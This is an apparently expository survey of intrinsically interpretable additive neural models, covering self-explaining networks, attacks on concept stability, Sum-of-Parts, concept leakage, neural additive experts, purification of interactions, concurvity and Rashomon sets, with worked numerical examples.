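$$\bigl\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x)\bigr\|$$

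The first term is the output's actual response to a small change in each input. The matrix $J_h(x)$ describes how the concepts respond to that change, so the second term is the response a reader would predict by treating the current coefficients as constants.

Suppose a model has one input, with $h(x) = x$ and $\theta(x) = x$, so that $f(x) = \theta(x)h(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$ the coefficient is 3, so a reader would expect raising the input by 0.1 to raise the output by 0.3. The output actually rises by 0.61, because the coefficient rises too. The true slope at $x = 3$ is 6, and the penalty is the difference between the slope and the coefficient, which is 3.

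The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in their experiments. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting. On the COMPAS data, a self-explaining network reached 82.0%, against 78.5% for logistic regression. The network's coefficients were also much more stable than the explanations from LIME and SHAP, two post-hoc methods. The penalty made the explanations for two people in the COMPAS data who differed only in recorded race more consistent with each other. Stability matters because, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, users often assume that an explanation for one input also applies to similar inputs.

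But the model is simple only near a given input. If income has a coefficient of 0.8 for one applicant, a reader can infer very little about its coefficient for someone with a quite different record. To find out how the coefficient varies, the reader would have to explain $\theta$, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola always made the more complex of the two networks.

Even a penalty of zero doesn't guarantee a simple model. The output of a ReLU network without biases equals its gradient times its input, $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$. If $\theta(x)$ is that gradient and $h(x) = x$, the penalty is zero at almost every input, however deep the network is. The coefficients are constant within each region where the network is linear, but they jump at the borders between regions. A deep network can have a huge number of these regions.

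Ji and colleagues list several other constraints on the coefficients. Attention makes them non-negative with a sum of 1, lasso methods limit the sum of their absolute values, and subset sampling sets exactly $K$ of them to 1 and the rest to 0. These constraints can make a list of coefficients shorter or easier to compare, but they don't restrict how the coefficient network computes it.

### Concepts, and attacks on them

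When nobody has defined the concepts in advance, the network has to learn them, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements:

- Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information. A decoder tries to reconstruct the input from them, and training penalises its errors.
- Diversity means that a few concepts with little overlap can represent each input. A sparsity penalty encourages this.
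- Grounding means that people can tell what each concept is. For each one, they display the training examples that activate it most.

Grounding is the least certain of the three. On the handwritten digits, one concept responded most to 7s and seemed to represent diagonal strokes, while another responded mostly to stylised 2s. But naming a concept from a handful of pictures means guessing how $h_i$ responds to all the others. The concepts can still be useful for finding mistakes. When a network trained on photographs classified a deer as a ship, its explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer".

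Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, tested whether the concepts are stable. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST, then searched for small changes to an image that would alter the concepts but not the predicted digit. In one case, the network still classified an altered 9 as a 9, but its concept values were close to those of a 2. The coefficients hardly changed. Across the test set, the distance in concept values between an altered image and an image of some other digit was typically smaller than the distance between an ordinary image and its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

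The stability condition has a gap here, because it limits the change in $\theta$ relative to the change in $h$. It doesn't limit the change in $h$ at all. In the measure of instability that follows from it,

$$\frac{\|\theta(x^*) - \theta(x)\|}{\|h(x^*) - h(x)\|}$$

a large jump in the concepts even improves the result, because it increases the denominator.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a network whose concepts are distances to 15 learned prototype images. Its coefficients are constants, so it scores a perfect zero on this measure. Before the attack, an ordinary picture of a 2 had distances of 0.23 and 0.34 to the two prototypes of a 2. The attack raised these to 1.29 and 1.12, leaving a 0 as the nearest prototype, at 0.94. The network still classified the picture as a 2, so a reader would see a 0 presented as the closest match for a 2.

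These altered images show that the penalty on coefficients does not guarantee stable concepts. They are worst cases that an attacker has to search for, so they don't show that concepts change sharply under ordinary noise. Zheng and colleagues suggest training on such images or adding a stability condition on $h$ itself. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) develops further attacks on self-explaining networks and related models, and proposes adversarial training as a general defence.

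### Attributing contributions to sets of inputs

A concept that reads the whole picture gives no guarantee about which part of the picture it responds to. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, define self-attributing neural networks, which restrict what each sub-model can read:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i(x)\, h(x_{G_i})$$

Here $G_i$ is a set of inputs, such as some patches of an image or some words of a text, and $h$ takes only those inputs. Neural additive models are the special case where each set has one input and the coefficients are fixed.

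BagNet and FRESH use larger sets. BagNet splits an image into fixed patches and scores each one separately with a specialised convolutional network, so each contribution belongs to a known patch. FRESH, which was designed for text, keeps the words with the highest attention scores in a trained language model and trains a second model to predict from those words alone. Its sum has only one term, so the contribution is the entire prediction. A reader learns which words the second model received, but not how much each one mattered.

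### A product of two inputs

You and colleagues use a simple mathematical test to argue that sub-models with one input are too restrictive. Let $\alpha_i = \theta_i(x)\,h(x_{G_i})$ be the contribution of set $i$, and let $f^*$ be the true function. Deleting a set of inputs $S$, by changing them to zero, should lower the output by the sum of the contributions that involve $S$. The deletion error is the difference:

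$$\Bigl|\,f^*(x) - f^*(x_{\neg S}) - \sum_{G_i \cap S \neq \emptyset} \alpha_i\,\Bigr|$$

The total deletion error adds this up over every possible $S$.

The function $f^*(x) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 1 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and deleting either input, or both, lowers the output to 0. The table compares these drops with the ones that three sets of contributions predict.

| Deleted | True drop | One-input parts, 1 and 1 | One-input parts, 0.5 and 0.5 | One group, contribution 1 |
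|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total error | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No other choice of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ brings the total error below 1. The three errors are $|1-\alpha_1|$, $|1-\alpha_2|$ and $|\alpha_1+\alpha_2-1|$. Without the absolute values, these expressions add up to exactly 1, and taking absolute values can't make the sum smaller.

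For longer products, You and colleagues used linear programming to calculate the lower bound. They found that the smallest possible total grows roughly exponentially up to 20 inputs, and they conjecture that this growth continues for more inputs. They found a similar pattern for insertion, in which inputs return one set at a time, when the true function is the sum of two overlapping products.

The smallest total grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but so does the number of possible deletions, and the average per deletion falls. For a product of two inputs, the average was 0.33. For ten inputs, the smallest total is 251 over 1,023 deletions, or about 0.25 each. For 20 inputs, it is 184,755 over 1,048,575 deletions, or about 0.18 each.

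The bound limits how well a single list of contributions can predict the effects of deletions. You et al. also treat it as a limit on accuracy, which doesn't quite follow. By their definition the coefficients may depend on the whole input, so a network with one-input parts can compute the product $x_1x_2$ exactly by using $x_1$ as a sub-model and $x_2$ as its coefficient. If the coefficients are fixed, one-input parts do limit accuracy, because no sum of one-input functions equals that product.

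The result for groups is more encouraging. If a polynomial's terms use $m$ different sets of inputs, $m$ groups, one for each set, are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. But a product of 20 inputs needs a sub-model that takes all 20, which is too many to plot. The theorem also assumes that the groups match the true function, so someone still has to find the right groups.

### How Sum-of-Parts works

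You and colleagues designed Sum-of-Parts to learn the groups. It converts an existing network, the backbone, into a self-attributing one in three steps.

1. The group generator reads the whole image and produces up to 20 masks. It uses a copy of most of the backbone, typically everything up to the second-to-last layer, and an attention module. Each mask keeps the 20% of patches with the highest attention scores.
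2. The backbone, whose weights stay frozen, receives the image once for each mask, with every other patch blanked out. Each time it returns a score for every class.
3. The group selector compares the backbone's internal representations of the masked images and gives each group a weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and many of them are exactly zero.

The final score is the weighted sum of the groups' scores. Suppose three groups have non-zero weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the backbone's scores for "beagle" are 8, 6 and 1. The contributions are 4.0, 1.8 and 0.2, which add up to a score of 6.0. Training adjusts only the generator and selector, and it requires correct labels but not examples of good groups.

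The table shows results on three tasks: classifying photographs (ImageNet-S), estimating two properties of the universe from simulated maps of matter (CosmoGrid), and judging answers to questions about a text (MultiRC). SHAP-F uses SHAP to find the most important 20% of the input, then gives the backbone only that part.

| Model | ImageNet-S, error rate | CosmoGrid, squared error | MultiRC, error rate |
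|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, whole input | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.318 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
| SHAP-F | 0.306 | 0.028 | 0.455 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | – | – |
| FRESH, adapted | 0.537 | – | 0.386 |

On ImageNet-S, Sum-of-Parts makes about half as many errors as BagNet but nearly three times as many as its own backbone. The comparison with the older designs is rough because BagNet uses a different kind of network and FRESH was adapted for ImageNet-S. The adapted version passes the selected patches to the frozen backbone, whereas the original trains a second model for them. Accuracy stopped improving at about five groups.

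Each contribution still comes from a complete image network, so a contribution of 4.0 from the patches around a dog's head does not show whether the backbone responded to the ears, the fur or a collar. Even so, the contributions are detailed enough for some purposes. On the CosmoGrid maps, groups that covered voids (large regions with little matter) contributed on average 50.7% of the prediction for the universe's average density of matter, and groups that covered dense clusters contributed 34.0%. Cosmologists who want to know which structures the model relies on can use these figures without examining how the backbone works.

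### What the masks might give away

The generator might do the classifying itself. Suppose it recognised beagles and always marked the same pattern of patches for them. The mask alone would then identify the class, and the weights and contributions would explain very little.

You et al. tested whether the masks reveal the class by training other networks to predict it from the masks alone. There are 1,000 classes, so guessing is right 0.1% of the time. A convolutional network reached 0.10% accuracy on masks from Sum-of-Parts, compared with 13.40% on masks from FG-F, a baseline that chooses patches by their gradients.

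This makes it unlikely that the masks encode the class in a way that such a network could learn to read. They still contain some information about the class, because a simpler linear probe reached 2.62%, about 26 times chance. It also scored between 2% and 4% on most of the baselines. Some of this information may be harmless, since a mask that follows the outline of a giraffe should reveal something about the class.

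The probe could also miss a larger problem. The generator processes the whole image before it selects any patches, so it could identify a beagle from the kennel behind it, then select whichever patches make the backbone predict "beagle". The positions of those patches would differ from photograph to photograph, so a probe given only the masks would not detect this. The selector could cause a similar problem, since the weight of one group can depend on what the other groups contain, and the probe doesn't examine the weights at all.

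The frozen backbone does limit this freedom, because it has to produce the class scores from the patches it receives. But a group's contribution can still depend on patches outside that group. Editing the kennel may change the groups the generator produces and the weights the selector assigns them, even though no group contained the kennel. The list of patches therefore records exactly what the backbone received, but not everything that influenced the score.

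### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. If the last step is linear, the model is an additive network in which each sub-model predicts one concept, usually from the whole input.

A concept's score can carry information unrelated to its name, which researchers call leakage. This makes the contributions harder to interpret than they look. Suppose the concept "heavy debt" has a score between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of −10. Two applicants both have heavy debt, and the second also has late payments. The concept predictor gives the first 0.80 and the second 0.90, so both clearly count as "yes". Their contributions are −8 and −9. The second applicant loses an extra point, which appears to be due to debt but is caused by late payments. Training the concept predictor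 and the last layer together encourages leakage because the extra information improves accuracy.

Checking the coefficients wouldn't help, because −10 is the same for both applicants. Checking the concept predictor's accuracy wouldn't help either, because the predictor is right about both applicants' debt. The reader would need to know what makes the score vary between 0.80 and 0.90, which is an explanation of the sub-model.

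One remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before the last step, so that both applicants get −10. This can reduce accuracy, because the named concepts may omit something the task needs. Another remedy is to train the concept predictor first, on concept labels alone. Training then no longer rewards scores that carry other information, but if late payments help to predict debt, the debt score may still vary with them.

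A third approach gives the extra information its own path. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes hybrid models in which the last step takes both the concepts and a set of unnamed values as input. In CB-LLM, a language model of this kind, adversarial training removes information about the concepts from the unnamed values, and regularisation encourages the model to rely on the concepts. Like an unrestricted network for the leftover error, the unnamed values can't be interpreted, but their effect is no longer attributed to a concept.

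Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. According to the survey, this captures more nuance. It also seems to leave more room for leakage.

### Several experts for each input

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, keep one contribution per input but let it vary with the other inputs. Each input $x_i$ has $K$ small networks, called experts, that read only that input. A gate reads all the inputs and decides how much weight each expert gets:

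$$o_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{ik}(x)\, g_{ik}(x_i), \qquad r_{ik}(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_k r_{ik}(x) = 1$$

The score is the intercept plus the sum of the $o_i$. The gate calculates the weights by adding up a term from every input and applying a softmax.

Suppose a model has two experts for late payments, and for an applicant with two late payments, the first returns −1.5 and the second −0.5. If the applicant has large debts, the gate might weight the experts 0.9 and 0.1, for a contribution of −1.4. If the applicant has no debts, it might weight them 0.2 and 0.8, for a contribution of −0.7. Whatever else the application contains, two late payments must contribute between −1.5 and −0.5, because a weighted average always lies within the range of the values it averages.

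Xiong and colleagues plot this range as a band around each input's curve. Unlike a band estimated from a sample of applicants, it also holds for applicants who differ from everyone in the training data. For California house prices, the band for longitude is wide between −120 and −119 degrees, where the same longitude includes both coastal and inland places.

The experts are one-input functions, so their curves explain them completely. The gate is harder to explain. A band shows the range a contribution could take, but not where each applicant falls within it. Xiong and colleagues argue that a reader needs only one plot per input, whereas models with pairs need a number of plots that grows with the square of the number of inputs. One plot per input is enough to show the contributions and their limits, but a full account of the predictions would also have to include the gate's weights. The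 gate has a matrix of weights for every ordered pair of inputs, so with ten inputs it has 100 matrices.

The plot for an input can also miss part of that input's effect. If an applicant clears their late payments, the late-payment contribution might rise from −1.4 to +0.5. But the gate for income also depends on late payments, so the income contribution might rise too, from +0.8 to +1.0. The late-payment plot would then show only 1.9 of the 2.1 increase in the score.

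A penalty controls how much freedom the gate has. It measures how far the experts for each input differ from their average, and a setting $\lambda$ determines its strength. If the experts all return the same value, the weights no longer matter and the model is an ordinary additive model. Xiong and colleagues measure how close a model comes to this with an additivity score. For each input, they divide the variance of the contribution that the input alone can account for by the contribution's total variance, then average the results over the inputs. The results on house prices were:

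| $\lambda$ | Additivity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

In the same experiments, a neural additive model had an error of 0.572, the best model with pairs 0.476, and XGBoost 0.443. Xiong and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.1$ for their main results, where the model is nearly as accurate as XGBoost. But at that setting, an input's own value on average leaves about 44% of the variance of its contribution unexplained. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 reduces accuracy very little and makes the curves somewhat more informative, so it looks like the better choice for this dataset.

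Most of the improvement seems to come from giving the gate the other inputs, rather than from having several experts. In slides on the model, Xiong and colleagues describe a version in which each input's gate receives only that input, and it was about as accurate as traditional additive models. The slides also show an interaction among average rooms, latitude and longitude, so the gate isn't limited to pairwise interactions.

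In a simulation, the true output follows a wave in $x_1$, and a second input, either −1 or 1, determines whether the wave is upside down. A neural additive model has to use one curve for both cases, so the waves cancel and the curve is nearly a straight line. With a small penalty, the expert model recovers both waves, and the edges of its band follow them. The band shows that something else changes the effect of $x_1$, which the nearly straight line hides.

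### Additive designs for language models

Researchers have also applied these ideas to text. Backpack language models give each word in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, which represent its different senses. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of the words so far:

$$y = \mathrm{Unembed}\Bigl(\sum_{i} \alpha_i(x)\, v_i\Bigr)$$

Each $v_i$ is a sense vector, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is a non-negative weight that depends on the context. The last step, Unembed, converts the sum into a score for every possible next word. The sense vectors don't depend on the context, so a list of the words each vector makes more likely could serve as a complete explanation of its behaviour. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* reports that editing particular sense vectors can change the model's behaviour in specific cases without broadly disturbing it. However,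 a Transformer computes the weights, so explaining why one sense of "bank" counts more than another in a given sentence still requires interpreting an ordinary deep network.

*Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K and Thirukovalluru, 2025) applies the additive design to documents with a regular structure, such as hospital admission notes. Its model, CALM, predicts a patient's outcome by adding one contribution from each section of the note, and the paper plots risk curves for the sections like those of a generalized additive model. A doctor can see whether the medical history raised the predicted risk more than the current medications did. But a section of free text has too many possible values for any plot to cover, so to find out which sentence in the history raised the risk, the doctor needs an explanation of the language model that processed it.

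B-cos language models, a third approach, replace a language model's linear layers with versions that respond most strongly when the input and the weights point in the same direction. For any one text, the whole calculation then reduces to a linear function of the input, with coefficients that depend on the text. The survey describes the resulting explanations as more faithful to the evidence the model uses, but the coefficients for one text still don't apply to another.

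The survey adds that researchers have tested most intrinsically interpretable language models only at small or moderate sizes. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy these designs would lose in a model with many billions of parameters.

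## Different sub-models that give the same predictions

Two additive networks can make the same predictions on all the available data with quite different sub-models. If a modeller plots every sub-model in both networks, the two sets of plots will differ, yet each will describe exactly how its own network predicts.

A plot can prove a claim about the model without proving the matching claim about the world. For example, a curve may show that the trained network takes off 1.2 points at the second late payment. This doesn't prove that borrowers with a second late payment are riskier than others with the same income and debt. The data support that claim only if they rule out other curves that fit equally well, which they often don't.

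### Constants

The simplest ambiguity comes from shifting a constant $\Delta$ between sub-models. The sub-models $f_1 + \Delta$ and $f_2 - \Delta$ have the same sum as $f_1$ and $f_2$, which is why modellers centre every curve on zero.

Centring is a convention, and its result depends on who is in the data. In the loan network, two late payments contribute −0.9 before centring and −0.6 afterwards if half of all applicants have two or more. If only one in a hundred does, the centred contribution is −1.19. A lender could truthfully tell the same applicant any of these numbers. The difference between two late payments and none is 1.2 points in every version, so reporting differences is safer.

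### Effects that move between curves and heat maps

When some sub-models take two inputs, centring isn't enough to rule out different sub-models that give the same predictions, because the whole curve of a one-input sub-model can be moved into the heat map of a two-input one. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that the resulting plots can seem to contradict each other. GAMI-Net's marginal clarity penalty discourages such moves during training.

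Suppose a lender's model gives one point to applicants who have both a steady job and a clean record, and nothing to anyone else (a logical AND). One network could represent this with two flat curves and a heat map that contains the point. Another could have curves that give one point for the job and one for the record, and a heat map that takes one point away from anyone who has either or both. The two networks give the same total for all four kinds of applicant, but in the first neither attribute matters by itself, while in the second each is worth a full point.

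Lengerich and colleagues resolve this by defining a pure interaction as variation that no smaller set of inputs can account for. The functional ANOVA, an older statistical method, splits a function in this way. It requires every row and every column of a heat map to average zero, so that anything a curve could express has to be in a curve. If the two attributes are independent and half of all applicants have each one, the split is:

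| Steady job | Clean record | Intercept | Job | Record | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |

Their algorithm, called purification, reaches this split by moving the row and column averages out of the heat map and into the curves. In the network that has the point in its heat map, the row for applicants with a steady job contains 0 and 1, which average 1/2. The algorithm subtracts 1/2 from that row, leaving −1/2 and +1/2, and adds 1/2 to the job curve. The columns now average −1/4 and +1/4, and the algorithm moves these amounts to the record curve. Finally, it moves the job curve's average of 1/4 to the intercept. With equal weights, one pass is enough. In general, the algorithm repeats the passes, and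 the amount still to be moved at least halves each time.

The predictions stay the same, so the original plots were not wrong about the model. But the explanation for an applicant with both attributes changes from one point for the combination to a quarter of a point each for the job, the record and their combination, added to the average.

The procedure is exact for models built from trees, because their heat maps are already tables. For a neural sub-model, a modeller would first have to approximate the heat map with a table on a fine grid.

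### The choice of population

An average needs a population, and a different population gives a different split. Here is the same AND rule when the two attributes are independent but more or less common:

| Applicants with each attribute | Rise in each curve from "no" to "yes" | Interaction's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 5% |

If nearly all of a bank's customers have a clean record, a steady job almost always earns the point, so the point looks like an effect of the job alone. If few customers have a clean record, a steady job rarely earns the point, because the rule requires both, and the effect looks like an interaction. An auditor who asks whether the model relies mainly on an interaction will therefore get opposite answers at two such banks, even though both use the same rule.

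Lengerich and colleagues think purification should use the true distribution of the inputs, but this is seldom known. They compared three substitutes: equal weight for every cell, weight in proportion to the training data, and a mixture of the two. In models trained on the COMPAS data, the choice considerably changed the strength of the effects, but whether the effects were purified at all mattered even more. Before purification, many of the one-input effects in boosted trees had the opposite sign from those in other additive models, but the effects agreed much better afterwards.

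Their other examples compare plots before and after purification. A heat map of Californian house prices by latitude and longitude originally put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This was an artefact of the high prices around Los Angeles and San Francisco, and it disappeared after purification. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the curve for age but greatly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, an input with many interactions. The second curve also became less smooth, because it took on roughness that had been in the heat maps, where nobody would have noticed it.

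Whether an interaction exists can depend on the link function. The product $x_1 x_2$ of two positive inputs contains an interaction, but its logarithm does not, because it is the sum $\log x_1 + \log x_2$. So income and debt may interact in the predicted probability of repayment but not in the score.

### Inputs that carry the same information

Purification chooses between descriptions of one function. A harder problem arises when the data cannot choose between different functions. Suppose that a lender records each applicant's income twice, from the application form and from the tax return, and that the two figures always agree in the training data. Three networks fit equally well:

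| Network | Both incomes are 2 | Form 3, tax return 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 2 | 3 |
| ½ form + ½ tax return | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 × form − 9 × tax return | 2 | 12 |

The networks give different predictions as soon as an applicant's two figures differ. The third network would favor anyone who overstates their income on the form. This is clear from its curves but not from its accuracy on the training data.

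Statisticians call the general case concurvity. Zhang and colleagues define it as occurring when some function of one input approximately equals a sum of functions of the others, $h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \ne i} h_j(x_j)$. Adding any multiple of $h_i$ to sub-model $i$ and subtracting the same multiple of each $h_j$ from the corresponding sub-model then hardly changes the predictions for realistic inputs. The problem is worse with neural sub-models than with splines, because neural sub-models can take many more shapes.

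Different sub-models can predict almost equally well even when their inputs overlap only partly. For example, suppose two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome equals $x_1$ plus noise with a variance of 1. The correct slopes are 1 and 0. A model with slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 has an expected squared error of 1.05 instead of 1, so it is only 5% worse, even though half of its total slope is on an input that has no effect.

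In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this kind of mistake for a sum of two sub-models. If $\rho$ is the highest correlation that any function of one sub-model's inputs can have with any function of the other's, the squared error in either sub-model is at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the model's avoidable prediction error. This factor is 5.3 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 50 for $\rho = 0.99$, and there is no limit when $\rho$ reaches 1.

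They also distinguish this problem from one caused by small samples. If 1,000 applicants all have different incomes, a flexible enough income curve can match any 1,000 values, including the debt curve's values for those applicants. The two effects are then interchangeable on the training data, even if income and debt are unrelated. More data can fix this, but the two income figures would remain indistinguishable with any amount of data from the same source.

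Interactions can also be ambiguous. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, the product $x_1 x_2$ and the curve $x_1^2$ have the same values there. In *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, Kuskova (2026) studies this problem in time-series networks where one variable can modify another's effect. Kuskova argues that whether an interaction is identifiable depends on the range of input combinations in the data rather than on the architecture, and proves that the decomposition is unique when that range meets certain conditions.

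### What the trained model still settles

The curves of a finished network are still unambiguous. If each sub-model reads only one input, anyone can hold the other inputs fixed, vary that one, and recover its curve up to a constant. The three income networks give different results on this test, so an auditor would use it to find the one that rewards overstatement.

The test requires input combinations that may never occur. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compares two common plots that differ on this point. A partial dependence plot sets one input to a chosen value for everyone, leaves their other inputs unchanged, and averages the predictions. Applied to an additive function, it recovers the sub-model's curve. A marginal plot averages the predictions only for people who have that value, and it recovers the curve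 only if the inputs are independent.

For the third income network, the partial dependence plot for the form has a slope of 10 and the marginal plot has a slope of 1. Both are correct. The partial dependence plot shows how the network's score changes when only the number on the form changes, which is what a regulator checking for manipulation needs. The marginal plot shows how scores differ between richer and poorer applicants, which someone describing the bank's customers needs.

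### Penalising correlated curves

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, try to prevent concurvity during training. They add a multiple $\lambda$ of the following penalty to the loss:

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\mathrm{Corr}\bigl(f_i(x_i),\, f_j(x_j)\bigr)\bigr|$$

This is the average absolute correlation between the outputs of two sub-models, over all pairs of the $p$ inputs. If every correlation is zero, no sub-model's output can be a weighted sum of the others', which rules out large effects that cancel.

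The penalty acts on the curves rather than the raw inputs because uncorrelated inputs can still produce correlated curves. In one of the paper's examples, $x_1$ is a standard normal variable and $x_2$ is its absolute value. The two are uncorrelated, but a network trained to predict $x_2$ can use $x_2$ directly or learn a V-shaped curve for $x_1$. The outputs of the two sub-models had a correlation of 0.92 without the penalty and −0.03 with it.

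Siems and colleagues trained 60 neural additive models with the penalty and 60 without it to predict Californian house prices. The contributions of population and number of households were large and mostly cancelled each other without the penalty, but both were small with it. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other inputs, stayed practically the same. The penalty raised the typical prediction error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

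This penalty makes a single model much easier to read, since a reader no longer has to subtract one large curve from another. It is less successful at settling what the data show. When two inputs were identical, the penalised network kept one and dropped the other, and the choice depended on the random starting weights. Correlated pairs in the house price data, such as latitude and longitude, showed a similar split, with the importance of each input forming two clusters across the 60 runs. Someone who trained only one of these models would see a clear answer and have no sign that another run might have reversed it.

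The penalty sometimes also pushes the network away from the correct contributions. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, and the two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The correct contributions then have a correlation of 0.9 too. If both curves are straight lines, the network can remove this correlation only by flattening one of them. The other then takes a slope of 1.9, and the model still explains 95% of the outcome's variance, even though it shows no effect for an input that matters just as much as the one it keeps.

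Pfeuffer and colleagues also object that decorrelation changes which effect the modeller is estimating. They consider a network with one sub-model for a brain scan and another for facts such as age. If ageing changes the brain and those changes raise the risk of disease, part of the scan's effect is predictable from age. Decorrelating the scan's contribution from age removes that part. The remainder may be the right quantity for some questions about fairness, but it isn't the full effect of the brain on the disease.

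They prefer to keep both effects and estimate them more carefully. They train the image network on one part of the data, then refit only its last layer and the effect of age on another part. To test this, they resampled brain scans from the UK Biobank so that age was misleadingly associated with heavy drinking. On test data without that association, an ordinary network's AUC dropped from about 0.70 to 0.62. The refitted model recovered most of the loss, while methods that removed the correlation after training recovered little. Pfeuffer and colleagues add that the split does not interpret the image effect. Even when the data determine how much the scan contributes, the sub-model that processes it is still a deep image network.

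### Two tests by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues argue that neither a small set of inputs nor a set of uncorrelated curves guarantees insight into the data. For the first point they generated seven related inputs and the outcome

$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \text{noise}$$

where $X_5$ is $X_3^2$ plus a little noise of its own. A neural additive model that received only $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, the three inputs in the formula, had a typical error of 0.528. With $X_3$ in place of $X_5$, the error was 0.539. The noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the gap between the models is about as large as the variation between training runs.

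The second model works because $X_5^3$ is close to $X_3^6$. Its plots show an effect of $X_3$ and do not include $X_5$. Both sets of plots are faithful to their own networks. But if somebody changed $X_5$ directly and nothing else, the outcome would change while the second model's prediction stayed the same. A method that selects a small set of inputs could easily return either model.

The other test uses two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and the function

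$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$$

Zhang and colleagues describe the individual effects as sloping downward and the interaction as increasing. When both inputs rise by 1, the output rises by 0.8. They fitted neural additive models with increasingly strong penalties on correlated curves. The curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, and it remained hard to say what either input contributed. They suggest a penalty that also detects nonlinear dependence.

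The example is a fair warning about uncorrelated curves, but its "individual effects" depend on how the function is written. The minimum of two numbers contains one-input effects that purification would move into the curves. If the inputs were independent, the purified curve for $x_1$ would have a slope of +0.4 at zero instead of −0.1. A penalty that didn't recover the downward slopes would therefore not necessarily have failed.

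### How far the remedies go

Several remedies, like purification, make the parts orthogonal. Zhang and colleagues accept that such constraints deal with constants and stop heat maps from absorbing curves, but they say the constraints are not enough for concurvity, where the inputs themselves overlap.

A Bayesian treatment could in principle show the remaining uncertainty as a band around each curve. Bouchiat and colleagues compute each band with the other sub-models held fixed, so their bands are too narrow for this where inputs overlap. In the earlier example with slopes of 1 and 0, suppose a modeller accepts any model whose squared error is at most 0.05 above the best. Each slope can then move by 0.22 in either direction if the other is fixed, or by 0.51 if both can vary.

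Bouchiat and colleagues estimate how strongly the output weights of each pair of sub-models are correlated to find candidate interactions. A strong correlation might also be a sign of concurvity, since it can mean that the data determine a combination of the two curves better than either curve alone.

Another approach is to compare models from different methods. Di Cecco fitted additive models to Californian house prices with several kinds of network and with boosted trees. Their curves for median income coincided over the whole range, and those for house age, latitude and longitude coincided wherever there was plenty of data. This suggests that non-uniqueness is often confined to certain inputs and to regions with little data. But average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco warns that agreement on correlated inputs like these may partly reflect the methods'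 shared preference for smooth curves.

### Showing experts the whole set

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, give up on finding one correct model. They describe all the models whose loss is below a chosen limit, which researchers call the Rashomon set. Their curves are step functions, so a model is a list of step heights $\omega$. Near the best model $\omega^*$, the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and the good models fill an ellipsoid:

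$$\tfrac12 (\omega - \omega^*)^{\top} H\, (\omega - \omega^*) \le \theta - L(\omega^*)$$

Here $\theta$ is the limit on the loss $L$, and $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Zhong and colleagues start from this ellipsoid, then enlarge and adjust it, with a penalty for including models whose loss is above the limit. Where two inputs overlap, the ellipsoid is long, because shifting effect from one to the other barely reduces accuracy.

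From this set, they compute the lowest and highest importance that an input has in any good model. In the example with two slopes, the first slope ranges from 0.49 to 1.51 and the second from −0.51 to 0.51, so every good model uses $x_1$, but some don't use $x_2$. No single set of curves could support this claim about the data, which holds even though neither slope is known precisely.

An expert can also ask for a good model whose risk never falls with age, or redraw part of a curve and have the program find the nearest good model. Sampling from the set also helps the expert judge suspicious jumps. A jump that appears in nearly all good models is probably a pattern in the data, and one that appears in only some of them is probably noise.

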